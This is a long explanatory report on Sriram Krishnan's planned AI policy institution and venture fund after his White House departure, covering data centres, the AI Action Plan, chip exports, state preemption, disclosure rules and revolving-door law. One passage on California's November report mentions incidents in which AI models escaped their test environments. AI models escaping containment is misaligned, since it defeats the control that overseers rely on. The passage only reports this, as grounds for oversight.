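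TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported that the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. These totals include postponed projects, which may still go ahead, as well as cancelled ones, so they overstate the industry's permanent losses. Opposition may not be fading despite the fall, because a count of blocked projects leaves out any that developers never propose. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) described governments acting before any developer applies, including New York, which launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the very large kind that cloud companies use.

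Public opinion favors the opposition, according to polling covered in TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. The article also reports that developers have begun to fight back and win some disputes.

Krishnan's remedy in office was faster permits. The Revolving Door Project quotes him as saying at the 2026 Hill & Valley Forum, a Washington gathering of technology investors and politicians, that the AI Action Plan would "make it easy for our builders to build". The plan would exempt many data centres from full environmental review and extend to them FAST-41, a federal process that coordinates permits for large projects. It also recommends opening federal land to data centres and their power plants, and training more electricians and cooling technicians. The training proposal still makes sense, since Martucci lists skilled labour among the main shortages.

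Faster federal permits do little when a county refuses to rezone farmland or a state stops approving projects. The White House's March proposals left those decisions to the states. Building data centres on federal land partly avoids this problem, but they still need power and often water from the surrounding area.

An outside body might therefore achieve more with state and county governments than in Washington. It could draft model agreements under which developers pay for their own grid connections and disclose their water use, and then check whether they comply. Krishnan has not proposed such work. Residents would have reason to distrust a group whose founder wants more data centres built, so it would probably have to oppose some bad projects before they believed its figures on the good ones.

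### The benefits of AI

The "clear path" to AI's benefits is the vaguest item on Krishnan's list. It could mean cheaper services, better jobs or more people using the technology. Access is probably not the main difficulty. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that a billion people used America's leading AI platforms and that more than three-quarters of them were outside the United States. Those rounded numbers imply up to 250 million users in the United States, which has about 340 million people.

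In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, however, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Krishnan has spent years arguing that the country must build faster, so he would start from an unpopular position.

He has met far more enthusiasm among people in the industry. In March, New India Abroad reported his impressions of the Hill & Valley Forum. He wrote that "everyone seemed so optimistic and energized" about tackling large problems together, including AI's effect on the economy, and he wanted government, industry and universities to cooperate more. An institution could bring the three together, but investors and officials at a technology forum are unlikely to share the worries of someone whose job AI might replace.

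The AI Action Plan treats slow adoption as the main barrier to AI's benefits, especially in large organisations and in fields such as health care. Among other things, it recommends:

- "regulatory sandboxes", where organisations can try out AI tools quickly under a regulator's supervision if they share their data and results
- studies of how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks
- a research hub at the Department of Labor to track AI's effect on workers
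- rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, and tax-free treatment of employers' spending on AI courses

Most of this helps organisations use AI and workers adapt to it. It does not guarantee workers a share of the gains, which is a serious gap if AI raises profits while holding down wages. The argument for the plan is that higher productivity and new industries will create opportunities for workers. That may well happen, but retraining works only if suitable jobs follow, and AI could change those jobs too.

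A small institution could test some of these claims directly by running trials in hospitals, schools or small businesses and publishing the failures along with the successes. This work would suit a staff of engineers and need little help from Congress, but nothing Krishnan has said in public shows that he is considering it.

### The American AI stack and chip exports

Krishnan gave his fullest summary of the AI Action Plan at Politico's AI & Tech Summit on 16 September 2025. Broadband Breakfast reported three aims: to build data centres, computing power and energy supplies; to give American model developers "the capacity and the resources" to compete; and to have the world use the American AI stack. The first aim covers energy and data centres, two of the problems in his farewell post. The summary does not mention the benefits for ordinary Americans. He may have added them in June because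 he had come to see public support as a problem, but one phrase is weak evidence for that.

He also had a simple test of success. "The metric is market share," he said at another event that week, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), which noted that this share is hard to calculate. It could mean chips sold, the number of people using a model, or the amount of work models do. These measures can give different results. If a company in Brazil runs a Chinese model on American chips, the United States gains a hardware customer but loses a model customer.

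The AI Action Plan would have the Commerce Department collect proposals from groups of companies to export complete packages of American chips, models, software and applications. Federal agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, would then help arrange the deals. The plan warns that countries that cannot buy American technology will turn to America's rivals and come to depend on them.

Allies could have the same worry about depending on the United States, particularly after Washington paused its technology deal with the United Kingdom over unrelated trade rules. Kratsios answered in India that American AI is more capable, more secure and better value than the alternatives. Those are good reasons to buy it, but buyers could still lose access if the US government cut them off. An institution that promoted the stack abroad would need a better answer to that worry.

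Selling chips to China is more contentious. *Sending AI chips to China gives US key market share* (Whitford, 2025) reports that Krishnan called the reason for it "very simple", which was that exports would increase America's share of the AI market. Sales bring American firms revenue and keep Chinese developers writing software for American hardware instead of Huawei's. Krishnan stressed that the United States was selling only older processors, such as Nvidia's H20, in limited numbers, and keeping its newer Blackwell chips at home. He said Elon Musk alone planned to have a million Blackwells running by early 2026.

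The security objection is that advanced chips are among the few things China's AI companies cannot easily make. Even a weaker chip adds to their computing power, and they can make up for some of the weakness by using more chips. Krishnan measures success by market share, and Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) noted that a focus on market share places a high value on global sales, including those to China. By this measure, a chip sold to a Chinese lab counts as an American gain even if the lab uses it to build a better competitor.

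The administration replied that it would still control the most powerful chips, as Kratsios had said in July 2025 (Nextgov/FCW, *White House tech director breaks down plan*). Both sides therefore wanted a limit but disagreed about where to set it. The right limit depends largely on whether access to American chips would make Chinese firms less willing to switch to domestic ones. That seems doubtful over the long run, because Beijing has strong reasons to support its own chipmakers whatever Washington sells. The market-share argument is more convincing for allies, who might otherwise buy Chinese systems, than for China itself. Krishnan's institution would probably campaign for exports to allies, but it is harder to predict whether it would also defend sales to China.

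### His record on regulation

Krishnan compared AI in 2025 to the internet in the 1990s and warned that heavy rules could stifle it. He also linked preemption to competition with China, telling the Politico summit that "we don't want California to set the rules for AI". California's size and its concentration of AI companies give its laws influence far beyond the state. The AI Action Plan was milder. It recommended limiting federal money for states with burdensome AI rules, but said Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. The December 2025 order went further, with plans for lawsuits.

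Critics object that Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, so removing state laws would leave many risks uncovered. California Governor Gavin Newsom made this objection in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), accusing Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to the companies. Supporters of preemption reply that a single federal standard would replace the state rules. Krishnan evidently expected Congress to act, since his farewell post described the order as "forming the basis for working with the Hill", according to ANI. But the supporters' reply works only if the federal standard has some force, and the White House's March proposals asked for no new regulator.

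He made a similar case at India's AI Impact Summit in 2026, where he said the European Union should be "less focused on governance and less focused on doomerism". He was criticising its AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and requires more openness about their use. The plan he helped write contains one of the better counterarguments. It attributes slow adoption partly to complex regulation, but also to distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". A hospital may be more willing to buy an AI tool if it knows what tests the tool has passed. Krishnan could answer that voluntary standards for each industry, which the plan proposes, would give buyers that confidence without a law as broad as Europe's.

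Krishnan was never against all oversight. In September 2025 he accepted that the government had a role in testing standards and in keeping sensitive equipment, such as advanced cooling systems, away from adversaries. The AI Action Plan would also fund research into why models behave as they do, since even their developers often cannot explain a particular output. But the least careful developer can refuse voluntary testing. When Krishnan defended early access for the government after leaving office, he was discussing only a few leading companies. That arrangement is workable while those companies build all the most dangerous models and agree to cooperate, but it offers less protection if a less cooperative developer catches up.

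An institution of engineers might also take up the plan's support for openness. The plan encourages open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify because the developer publishes their internal parameters. Start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and academics can run experiments that a closed model does not allow. The plan also recommends giving researchers more access to computing power and requiring federally funded scientists to disclose the non-sensitive datasets they use with AI. It notes that open models could become global standards, which links openness to the contest for market share.

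The main danger of open models is that developers cannot recall them and users can remove their safeguards. Supporters reply that if American companies hold back, people will use Chinese open models. That is a reason to publish many models, but it does not justify releasing one that gives criminals a major new capability. The plan leaves the decision to release a model to its developer. If the institution promoted open research, it would have to say who should test the most capable models before release and what should happen if a model fails.

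### What governments and companies now propose

On 4 June, two days before Krishnan announced his departure, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the bill would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the freeze covers state laws on AI development, and leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would face audits twice a year. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected within days. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers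 of advanced AI.

By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a much stronger draft. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Since March, the federal regulation proposed in exchange for preemption seems to have grown from almost none to audits, and then to a power to stop a release. That power comes close to the "FDA for AI" that Krishnan says the country will not have. Both texts are drafts, and the Democrats who take over Congress in January may ask for more.

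California is moving in the direction he hoped to prevent. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described this as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The resulting report, published on 18 November, recommends that the state set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and use. It also recommends letting the state order an emergency shutdown and capping recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. The governor's office justified these steps by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. Most of these recommendations would probably need legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January.

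Some heads of AI companies are asking for limits too. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and giving the government power to block risky training runs. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the September call.

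This is awkward for Krishnan, who used to quote Sacks's advice on American technology companies, "let them cook". Sacks, though, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. That is a reasonable worry about expensive audits, which large developers can afford more easily than start-ups. But the dangers could still be real, and Congress could exempt smaller developers whose models pose little risk.

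If Krishnan keeps to his past views, his institution would most likely support preemption, accept some government testing and oppose compulsory approval of new models. That was close to the administration's position in June 2026. In the new Congress, he may be able to get preemption only by accepting the approval powers he opposes.

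## Who might pay for it, and what would the public be able to see?

Nobody has publicly named a donor to the planned institution, or any company, university or think tank connected with it. Krishnan mentioned no backer in his farewell post, and none appeared in the June stories about his plans. His profile on the One Giant Leap website lists his affiliation as "Former White House". University endowments have been mentioned as possible investors, but only in the venture fund.

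Any guess about funders therefore starts with the people and firms Krishnan already knows. They would probably be willing to talk to him, but these ties are not evidence that he has asked anyone for money for an institution or received any.

### Andreessen Horowitz and Elon Musk

His closest tie is to Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), his employer until 2024. He consulted for the firm for nine months before it made him a partner, according to its hiring announcement.

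Its two founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, give heavily to politics. The Revolving Door Project found that each gave $15 million in the 2024 campaign, including $12.5 million to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. In 2025 Andreessen gave Fairshake another $11.9 million and gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs the AI industry, according to the project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026).

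A think tank would be cheap by comparison. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, a staff of 20 would cost $5 million a year, and a gift the size of Andreessen's to Leading the Future would fund it for two and a half years. The firm also has a commercial interest in AI policy, because it has at least 125 AI companies in its active portfolio and a stake in OpenAI. But its founders already fund groups with much the same aims, so they may see no need for another.

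Andreessen also has a financial connection to Krishnan's family. In May 2025, while Krishnan was working at the White House, his wife, Aarthi Ramamurthy, launched a venture firm, Schema Ventures. *Aarthi Ramamurthy unveils Schema Ventures’ $20 million first fund* (Garfinkle, 2025) lists Andreessen among the fund's investors, along with Garry Tan, Elad Gil and a fund run by the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, but does not give the amounts they invested. Ramamurthy runs the fund alone and backs young companies, mostly ones that make software tools for developers.

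Nothing suggests that this broke any rule. Federal law treats a spouse's financial interests as the official's own, and without a waiver, an official may not work on a particular matter that would directly affect those interests. Broad strategies such as the AI Action Plan generally fall outside that ban. Still, Andreessen was investing in Krishnan's wife's business while Krishnan helped write policy for an industry in which Andreessen's firm had large holdings. That tie is more recent and more personal than Krishnan's old job.

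Krishnan advised Elon Musk during the purchase of Twitter in 2022, according to NTD's *Former Musk Adviser Sriram Krishnan Leaving White House AI Role* (2026). Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections and controls an AI developer, so he has the means and a motive to fund AI policy work. No outlet has reported that he is funding Krishnan's planned institution.

Krishnan also advised several start-ups before he joined Andreessen Horowitz, including Cameo, Figma, Notion and Scale, according to the firm's announcement. Scale is the most relevant because it prepares training data for AI developers and has worked for the Pentagon. Start-ups often pay their advisers in shares, but it is not publicly known whether Krishnan received any or still had them when he entered government.

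### The missing financial disclosure

The public financial disclosure that senior federal officials file could answer that question. It lists their outside positions, larger debts and any asset worth more than $1,000, with values in broad ranges, and it covers spouses too. For Krishnan, the most interesting entry would be any remaining stake in Andreessen Horowitz's funds, since partners who leave a venture firm often keep a share of future profits from funds they helped run.

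No such form from Krishnan has turned up, and searches found no page for him in ProPublica's *Trump Team Financials*, which holds 3,196 documents from 1,573 appointees.

He may have filed a confidential form instead, which goes to government ethics officials and stays private. Trump named him to OSTP, where the Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2025) counted 128 confidential filers and only seven public ones. The report also found that no new OSTP official outside the Senate-confirmed posts had to file a public report between January 2024 and July 2025. Krishnan started in January 2025, so if OSTP handled his paperwork, he was almost certainly a confidential filer. In that case the inspectors probably saw his form, because they examined the confidential reports of 15 newcomers from 2025. They found that all of the reports were on time and that no conflict of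 interest was left unaddressed.

The White House Office, the president's own staff, may instead have employed him, which would fit his title, "Senior White House Policy Advisor". OSTP also had just 21 full-time employees for all those filers, so many people working there were evidently on another payroll. Most senior White House staff who earn more than $150,000 probably have to file publicly, according to the news site NOTUS. It found that at least five top officials' reports were missing from the ethics office's database, and that the first version of a form from the head of the Domestic Policy Council left out a $245,675 salary from Trump's campaign. A White House official told NOTUS that "nothing is being withheld" and blamed delays on filers who were still gathering information.

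Anyone can request an official's report through a form on the White House's *Public Disclosures* page, so a request might settle the matter. If Krishnan was a public filer, he also had to file a final report within 30 days of leaving, or by about the end of July, unless he got an extension. That report would show what he owned when he left government, but not who has backed him since.

### What each legal form would reveal

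How much the public learns about the institution's money depends mostly on its legal form. American think tanks are usually 501(c)(3) organisations, which pay no income tax and whose donors can deduct their gifts. These are either public charities, which draw on many sources of money, or private foundations, which usually depend on one. A 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organisation, is also tax-exempt but has more freedom to lobby and campaign.

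| Form | What it may do | Who may fund it | Are donors public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Research, education and limited lobbying, but no campaigning for or against candidates | Anyone, including companies and foreign donors, though it needs fairly broad support | No. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gets the names of large donors, but the public does not |
| 501(c)(3) private foundation | Grants and research, almost no lobbying and no campaigning | Usually one person, family or company | Yes, for those who give $5,000 or more in a year |
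| 501(c)(4) | Unlimited lobbying for its mission, and election work if that is not its main activity | Anyone, but foreign money may not pay for election work | Mostly no. Even the IRS no longer collects the names, though donors who pay for election advertising may have to be named |
| Super PAC | Unlimited independent spending on elections | US citizens, permanent residents, companies, unions and non-profits, but no foreign donors or federal contractors | Yes, for those who give more than $200 in a year |
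| Private company | Any lawful business, including research and lobbying | Owners, investors, lenders and customers | No |

Public charity status would suit the body that The Information described in June, an organisation of engineers supporting the administration's AI plans. The limit on lobbying would hardly restrict it. Most charities can choose a fixed formula that lets them spend on lobbying an amount equal to 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their mission, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, capped at $1 million in total. A think tank with a budget of $5 million could therefore spend $400,000 a year on lobbying. Tax law also defines lobbying as trying to influence legislation, so helping the White House draft an executive order does not count, and the Trump administration has set much of its AI policy through executive orders.

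The requirement for broad support could be more of a problem. A charity normally has to get at least a third of its money from the public or from government over five years, and gifts from any one donor count as public support only up to 2% of the total. Suppose the institution raised $10 million in that time, with $8 million from one billionaire and the rest from many small donors. Only $200,000 of the billionaire's money would count, which would bring public support to $2.2 million, or 22%. The institution would fail the one-third test but could still pass a looser one, which requires 10% and some evidence that it is trying to attract more donors. If it failed both, it would become a private foundation and have to name its large donors from then on.

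However, the IRS treats a new organisation as a public charity for its first five years if the organisation can reasonably expect to pass the test later. One rich backer could therefore fund Krishnan's institution through the rest of Trump's term without appearing in any of the institution's public filings.

The backer's own filings might reveal who is paying. A private foundation must list every grant it makes, and a public charity must list grants above $5,000 to other organisations, so a reporter can search those lists for the institution's name. Individuals don't file such lists. A donor can also give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that passes the money on as the donor recommends. The grant then appears under the charity's name.

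Krishnan could also start the institution as a project of an existing charity, as many policy groups do, instead of setting up a new organisation. The charity would receive the donations, employ the staff and file one tax return for everything it does. The Revolving Door Project began this way at another think tank, the Center for Economic and Policy Research. Krishnan's project could already exist in this form without appearing in the tax records.

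A super PAC is the most open form in the table, but it fits his reported plans worst because it exists to influence elections. Its openness is also limited, because when a 501(c)(4) or a little-known company donates, the super PAC's report names that organisation but often not the people behind it.

### When the first figures would appear

If Krishnan had founded a charity in September 2026 with a calendar tax year, its first tax year would end on 31 December. Its annual return, Form 990, would be due on Monday 17 May 2027, because the usual deadline of 15 May falls on a Saturday. The charity could get an automatic six-month extension to 15 November 2027 without giving a reason, so it could be 14 months old before it had to file.

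The wait could be longer, because a new charity that has raised or been promised no more than $75,000 in its first tax year can file an electronic "postcard" that gives its name and address but no accounts. Its first return with accounts would then cover 2027 and could arrive as late as November 2028, after the presidential election.

The public copy of a full return shows a good deal:

- total income and spending, and how much went on lobbying
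- the pay of directors, officers and the best-paid staff
- grants to other organisations, and payments to the largest contractors
- certain transactions with insiders, such as a loan to a director

It leaves out donors' names and addresses. It is supposed to include the size of each large gift, unless that would identify the giver. A reader might learn that someone gave $8 million and have no way to find out who.

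Other documents could appear sooner. A new non-profit registers with a state when it forms, though some states require little more than a name and an agent's address. To be tax-exempt from the start, it must apply to the IRS within 27 months of forming. The application describes the planned work, the people in charge and a projected budget, and it becomes public once the IRS approves it.

The venture fund would probably appear in official records much sooner. A fund normally files Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, within 15 days of its first sale, which is the date the first investor is irrevocably committed. The form gives the fund's name, the people who run it, the amount they want to raise, the amount sold so far and the number of investors. Anyone can read it online, but like the charity's return, it does not name the backers. Some managers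 file late or not at all, because a fund does not lose its exemption from registering the offering just by failing to file.

The public could learn within weeks how much Krishnan had raised for his fund, but might wait more than a year to learn how much a think tank had raised.

### The conflict-of-interest argument

The Revolving Door Project's profile of Krishnan is part of a series called "AI Villains and the Trump Administration". It describes his career in the technology industry and his former bosses' political donations alongside the policies he helped draft, and plainly implies that he served the industry he came from. The profile does not allege that he profited from a decision or took instructions from Andreessen Horowitz. It also omits his wife's fund, which would have been better evidence than most of what it includes.

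In May, the Revolving Door Project made the argument more openly about the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks and Kratsios, Krishnan's two seniors in government, chair the council together, and Andreessen is a member. Twelve of its 13 members are technology executives or investors. The watchdog argued that they can lobby the president directly for their own companies without hiring lobbyists. As an informal adviser with a think tank, Krishnan could similarly bring officials his donors' concerns in the form of research.

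Critics have a stronger case against Sacks, who kept investments in the industry while he was making policy for it. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he and his firm still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. The White House had granted him ethics waivers, which let officials work on matters that affect their own finances. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. The waivers describe his remaining investments as "not so substantial" as to affect his work, according to the New York Times article *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025). Outsiders cannot check that description because his public filings do not give the value of those stakes.

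Krishnan had left his firm before he took office, and nobody has reported that he kept anything on that scale, but the comparison is incomplete without his disclosure. His conflict is likely to grow now that he has left government. If he raises the venture fund, he will own stakes in AI companies while advising the administration on AI, and the ethics rules for federal employees won't apply to him as long as he has no formal post.

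The administration answers that people who know the industry give better advice. A White House spokeswoman told the Times that Sacks's insights were "an invaluable asset". The farewell statement for Krishnan, which PYMNTS quoted, similarly praised him for "leaving behind his immensely successful private sector career". The argument is strong because officials who write rules on chips or model testing need to know how companies build and sell these things, and if they have nobody of their own to ask, they will ask the companies' lobbyists. Krishnan worked on software products for more than a decade. An institution staffed with engineers could also catch technical mistakes that lawyers and economists would miss.

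His experience is a reason to listen to him, but it would be just as useful if he published a list of his donors and of the companies his fund had invested in. Officials could then see, for instance, whether a paper in favour of faster chip exports came from a group funded by a chipmaker.

### Do donors shape what think tanks publish?

The best statistical evidence covers non-profits in general. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched gifts from the charitable foundations of large American companies with the comments that companies and non-profits submit on proposed federal regulations. After a company's foundation gave to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same regulations as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely. To regulators, the two sets of comments would appear independent.

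The pattern has two possible explanations. The money may change the non-profit's views, or it may go to groups that already agree with the company and help them speak up. Only the first would mean that the company had bought an opinion, but in both cases its view gets more attention than it otherwise would.

Pressure is sometimes easier to see in individual cases. Lipton, Williams and Confessore (2014) reported in the New York Times that Norway had agreed to pay the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, $5 million to press American officials to double spending on a foreign aid programme. A former visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution's centre in Qatar told them he had been warned not to criticise the Qatari government in his papers. The think tanks insisted that their research was independent.

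The case closest to Krishnan's field is New America, a think tank that had received more than $21 million from Google, its then chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation. In 2017 it parted with Barry Lynn and his team, who studied monopolies, two months after Lynn publicly praised a European fine against Google. Lynn blamed pressure from Google. New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, denied this and said that he had repeatedly failed to work openly with colleagues. Outsiders cannot be sure who was right, but they could ask whether Google's money played a part because New America published the names of its donors.

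Donors would have little need to change Krishnan's mind. He was arguing for faster AI development and lighter rules before he entered government, and people who agree with him are the most likely to fund the institution. Their influence would more probably show in what it chose not to study. If it depended on AI investors, it might publish excellent work on power lines but never study whether its donors' products were putting people out of work, and readers rarely notice such omissions.

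There are decent reasons to let donors stay anonymous, since people who give to unpopular causes may face harassment or lose business. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state their major donors' names, which the state was meant to keep confidential, because the rule burdened freedom of association. The case for anonymity is strongest for small donors and vulnerable groups, and much weaker for a billionaire or an AI company paying to influence how the government treats their industry.

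None of the legal forms would stop Krishnan from naming his donors. Brookings publishes a yearly list of its donors, grouped by the size of their gifts. But the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank that campaigns for more openness, found in January 2025 that 18 of 50 leading American think tanks in its field disclosed no donors.

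## How do former officials keep influence, and what rules limit them?

Anyone who funded Krishnan's institution would be paying partly for his contacts. He helped write the administration's AI strategy, and in July he said he still talked to his friends in the administration all the time. Federal law limits how former officials may use such contacts, but mainly when they represent someone else in a particular deal or dispute. They have far more freedom to try to shape policy in general.

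### The law on leaving office

The main criminal statute limiting former officials is section 207 of title 18 of the US Code. It sets a permanent ban, a two-year ban and a cooling-off period, according to the text on govinfo, the government's document service. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if wilful.

The permanent ban applies to any specific matter in which an official took part "personally and substantially", and it lasts as long as the matter does. He may not try to influence the matter's outcome by contacting a federal agency or court on someone else's behalf. The matter must have involved specific parties when he worked on it, as a contract, licence application or lawsuit does, and the United States must be a party or have a direct and substantial interest.

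If Krishnan helped arrange the May agreements under which Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let the government test their models, the permanent ban means he could never ask the Commerce Department, on Microsoft's behalf, to relax the company's agreement. The ban would not stop him from lobbying on the AI Action Plan the day after leaving, because a national strategy has no specific parties. USDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Post-Employment Restrictions* (2026), the Agriculture Department's guidance for its own staff, confirms that the permanent and two-year bans cover only matters with specific parties. Most of Krishnan's known work was on broad policy, so the permanent ban probably affects him very little.

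The two-year ban covers specific matters that were pending under an official's responsibility during his last year, even if he never worked on them. For example, it stops a former department head from lobbying on a contract that a subordinate handled. An official is responsible for a matter if he has the authority to approve, reject or direct what the government does about it. For Krishnan, the ban would run until about the end of June 2028, but it too may not cover much, because his post had no statutory powers.

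The cooling-off period is broader but applies only to senior staff. For one year, a former senior official may not ask his old department for official action on anyone else's behalf, even on general policy. If it applied to Krishnan, he could not ask the White House science office, OSTP, to revise the AI Action Plan on behalf of his institution until about the end of June 2027. The statute treats the Executive Office of the President as a single agency, so the ban would cover the rest of the White House too. He could still approach the Commerce Department, unless it had lent him to OSTP.

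A stricter version applies to the vice president and the president's most senior aides. For two years after leaving office, they may not lobby the top political appointees of any department.

### Did Krishnan count as senior?

Whether an official legally counts as senior depends mainly on pay, so Krishnan's title, senior policy adviser, does not settle his status. An official is senior if his basic salary is at least 86.5% of a rate set for high-ranking appointees, a threshold of $197,220 in 2026. The staff list that the White House (2025) sent to Congress shows several people with Krishnan's title earning only $83,500. Some presidential appointees in the White House Office count as senior whatever they earn.

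Hardly anyone on an ordinary White House salary reaches the $197,220 threshold. NOTUS's *Meet the Highest-Paid White House Staffers* (2026) reports that the top rate for regular staff was $195,200. Staff on loan from other agencies could earn up to $197,200, the maximum on the general federal pay scale in Washington, but part of that is usually a regional supplement that does not count as basic pay.

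Krishnan does not appear on the White House staff list for 1 July 2025, which includes staff on loan as well as regular employees. His absence makes it more likely that he worked for OSTP, where Trump had said he would serve, and that his financial disclosure was therefore confidential. It also means he is unlikely to have held one of the White House appointments that automatically count as senior. OSTP could have put him on a separate, higher pay scale for executives or specialists, but his salary is not public. He was still probably not senior in the legal sense, so the cooling-off period probably never applied to him.

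The pay test can miss influential people. Ryan Baasch, for example, earned $121,500 in 2025, and Axios described him as continuing Sacks's and Krishnan's work inside the White House.

### What the law leaves open

Section 207 does not stop former executive officials from lobbying Congress, so Krishnan could have started campaigning for a preemption bill as soon as he left, even if he had been senior. He would have to register as a lobbyist only if he made more than one lobbying contact for an employer or client and spent at least a fifth of his working time for them on lobbying.

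He can also publish articles, give speeches and testify under oath. He may speak to officials about general policy if he is only giving his own views, because the bans cover contacts on behalf of someone else. This distinction becomes harder to draw once he runs an organisation, because a conversation about chip exports might reflect his own opinion, his institution's programme and the interests of a company in his fund at once.

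The rules leave former officials the most room to give advice behind the scenes. The three bans cover communications and appearances, so a former official may usually plan a lobbying campaign, write the arguments and tell a colleague whom to call. But unsigned work can still count as a communication from the person who wrote it. The ethics regulations, in a copy on CustomsMobile, give the example of a consultant who writes a report for a client, knowing that the client will send it to her old agency. She leaves off her own name, but the report carries her firm's name and she expects the agency to know who wrote it. Krishnan therefore could not avoid a ban simply by leaving his name off a paper from his institution.

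The type of institution would matter if Krishnan did face a cooling-off period. During that year, an employee of an accredited university may contact his old government department on the university's behalf, but an employee of a think tank may not. Another exception covers purely scientific or technical information, if the agency has approved a procedure for it. This could help former officials on a staff of engineers explain how to test a model, but would not let them argue for a weaker rule.

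The law restricts advice as well as direct contact mainly when former officials work for foreign governments. For a year after leaving office, former senior officials may not help a foreign government influence a US agency's decision, even if they never contact the agency themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws for Federal Personnel* lists this rule separately from the ordinary cooling-off period. The rule could matter to Krishnan if he was senior, because he took part in AI diplomacy with Gulf states that want American chips. It would not stop a foreign state from investing in his fund. Whatever his rank, he might have to register as a foreign agent if he lobbied for a foreign government.

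### No ethics pledge

Presidents often go beyond the statute by making political appointees sign an ethics pledge. Trump's first-term pledge barred former appointees from lobbying for five years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog groups press Trump to reimpose ethics executive order*. He cancelled the pledge as he left office. His order, on the archived White House website, released current and former employees from their commitments at noon on 20 January 2021.

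President Biden's pledge lengthened the cooling-off period. It also imposed a one-year ban on "shadow lobbying", or advising lobbyists behind the scenes, as The Hill's *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions* (2025) explains. This restricted some conduct that section 207 allows. Trump revoked the pledge on his first day back in office through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

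The Campaign Legal Center's *On Day One of His Presidency, Trump Ignored Yet Another Ethics Norm* criticised Trump for signing more than two dozen orders that day without issuing ethics rules of his own. He does not appear to have issued a pledge since, so Krishnan almost certainly left without signing one. Even the five-year ban would have let Krishnan run a think tank, publish its work and talk to the press, although it might have stopped him from lobbying his old office on the think tank's behalf.

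### What is an "outside adviser"?

Sacks said that Krishnan would stay on as an outside adviser. "Outside adviser" is not a legal category, and a person who only offers officials his views is a private citizen.

Sacks was a special government employee, meaning he worked for the government temporarily. Such employees may be paid or unpaid. Federal law counts them as officers or employees, according to the definition reproduced by the law firm Combs Waterkotte, and most conflict-of-interest rules apply to them.

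| | Regular employee | Special government employee | Outside adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | None | 130 days in any 365 | None |
| Conflict-of-interest law | Applies in full | Applies, with some rules relaxed | Does not apply |
| Financial disclosure | Public or confidential, depending on the post | Often confidential | None |
| Section 207 after leaving | Applies | Applies, but there is no cooling-off period for those who worked fewer than 60 days in their last year | Does not apply to the outside work |

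The rules for special employees have gaps too. The GAO, Congress's audit office, noted in an August 2026 review of staff at the Department of Government Efficiency that such employees may have large outside interests that conflict with their duties. CREW's *If White House employees are working for free, what are they getting* points out that not all of them must file public disclosures. Special employees can also get ethics waivers, as Sacks did. These waivers at least create a written record that outsiders can criticise, which is missing for outside advisers because they don't need waivers.

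Whether an outside adviser counts as a government employee depends on what he does as well as on his paperwork. In 1977 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that an informal adviser to the president did not become a government employee by giving him personal advice. But the adviser was also in charge of coordinating the administration's work on a particular subject, and the office said he should become a special government employee for that work. By this standard, Krishnan can answer a phone call from the White House about data centres as a private citizen. If he regularly called meetings of officials or assigned them tasks, he would probably need an appointment.

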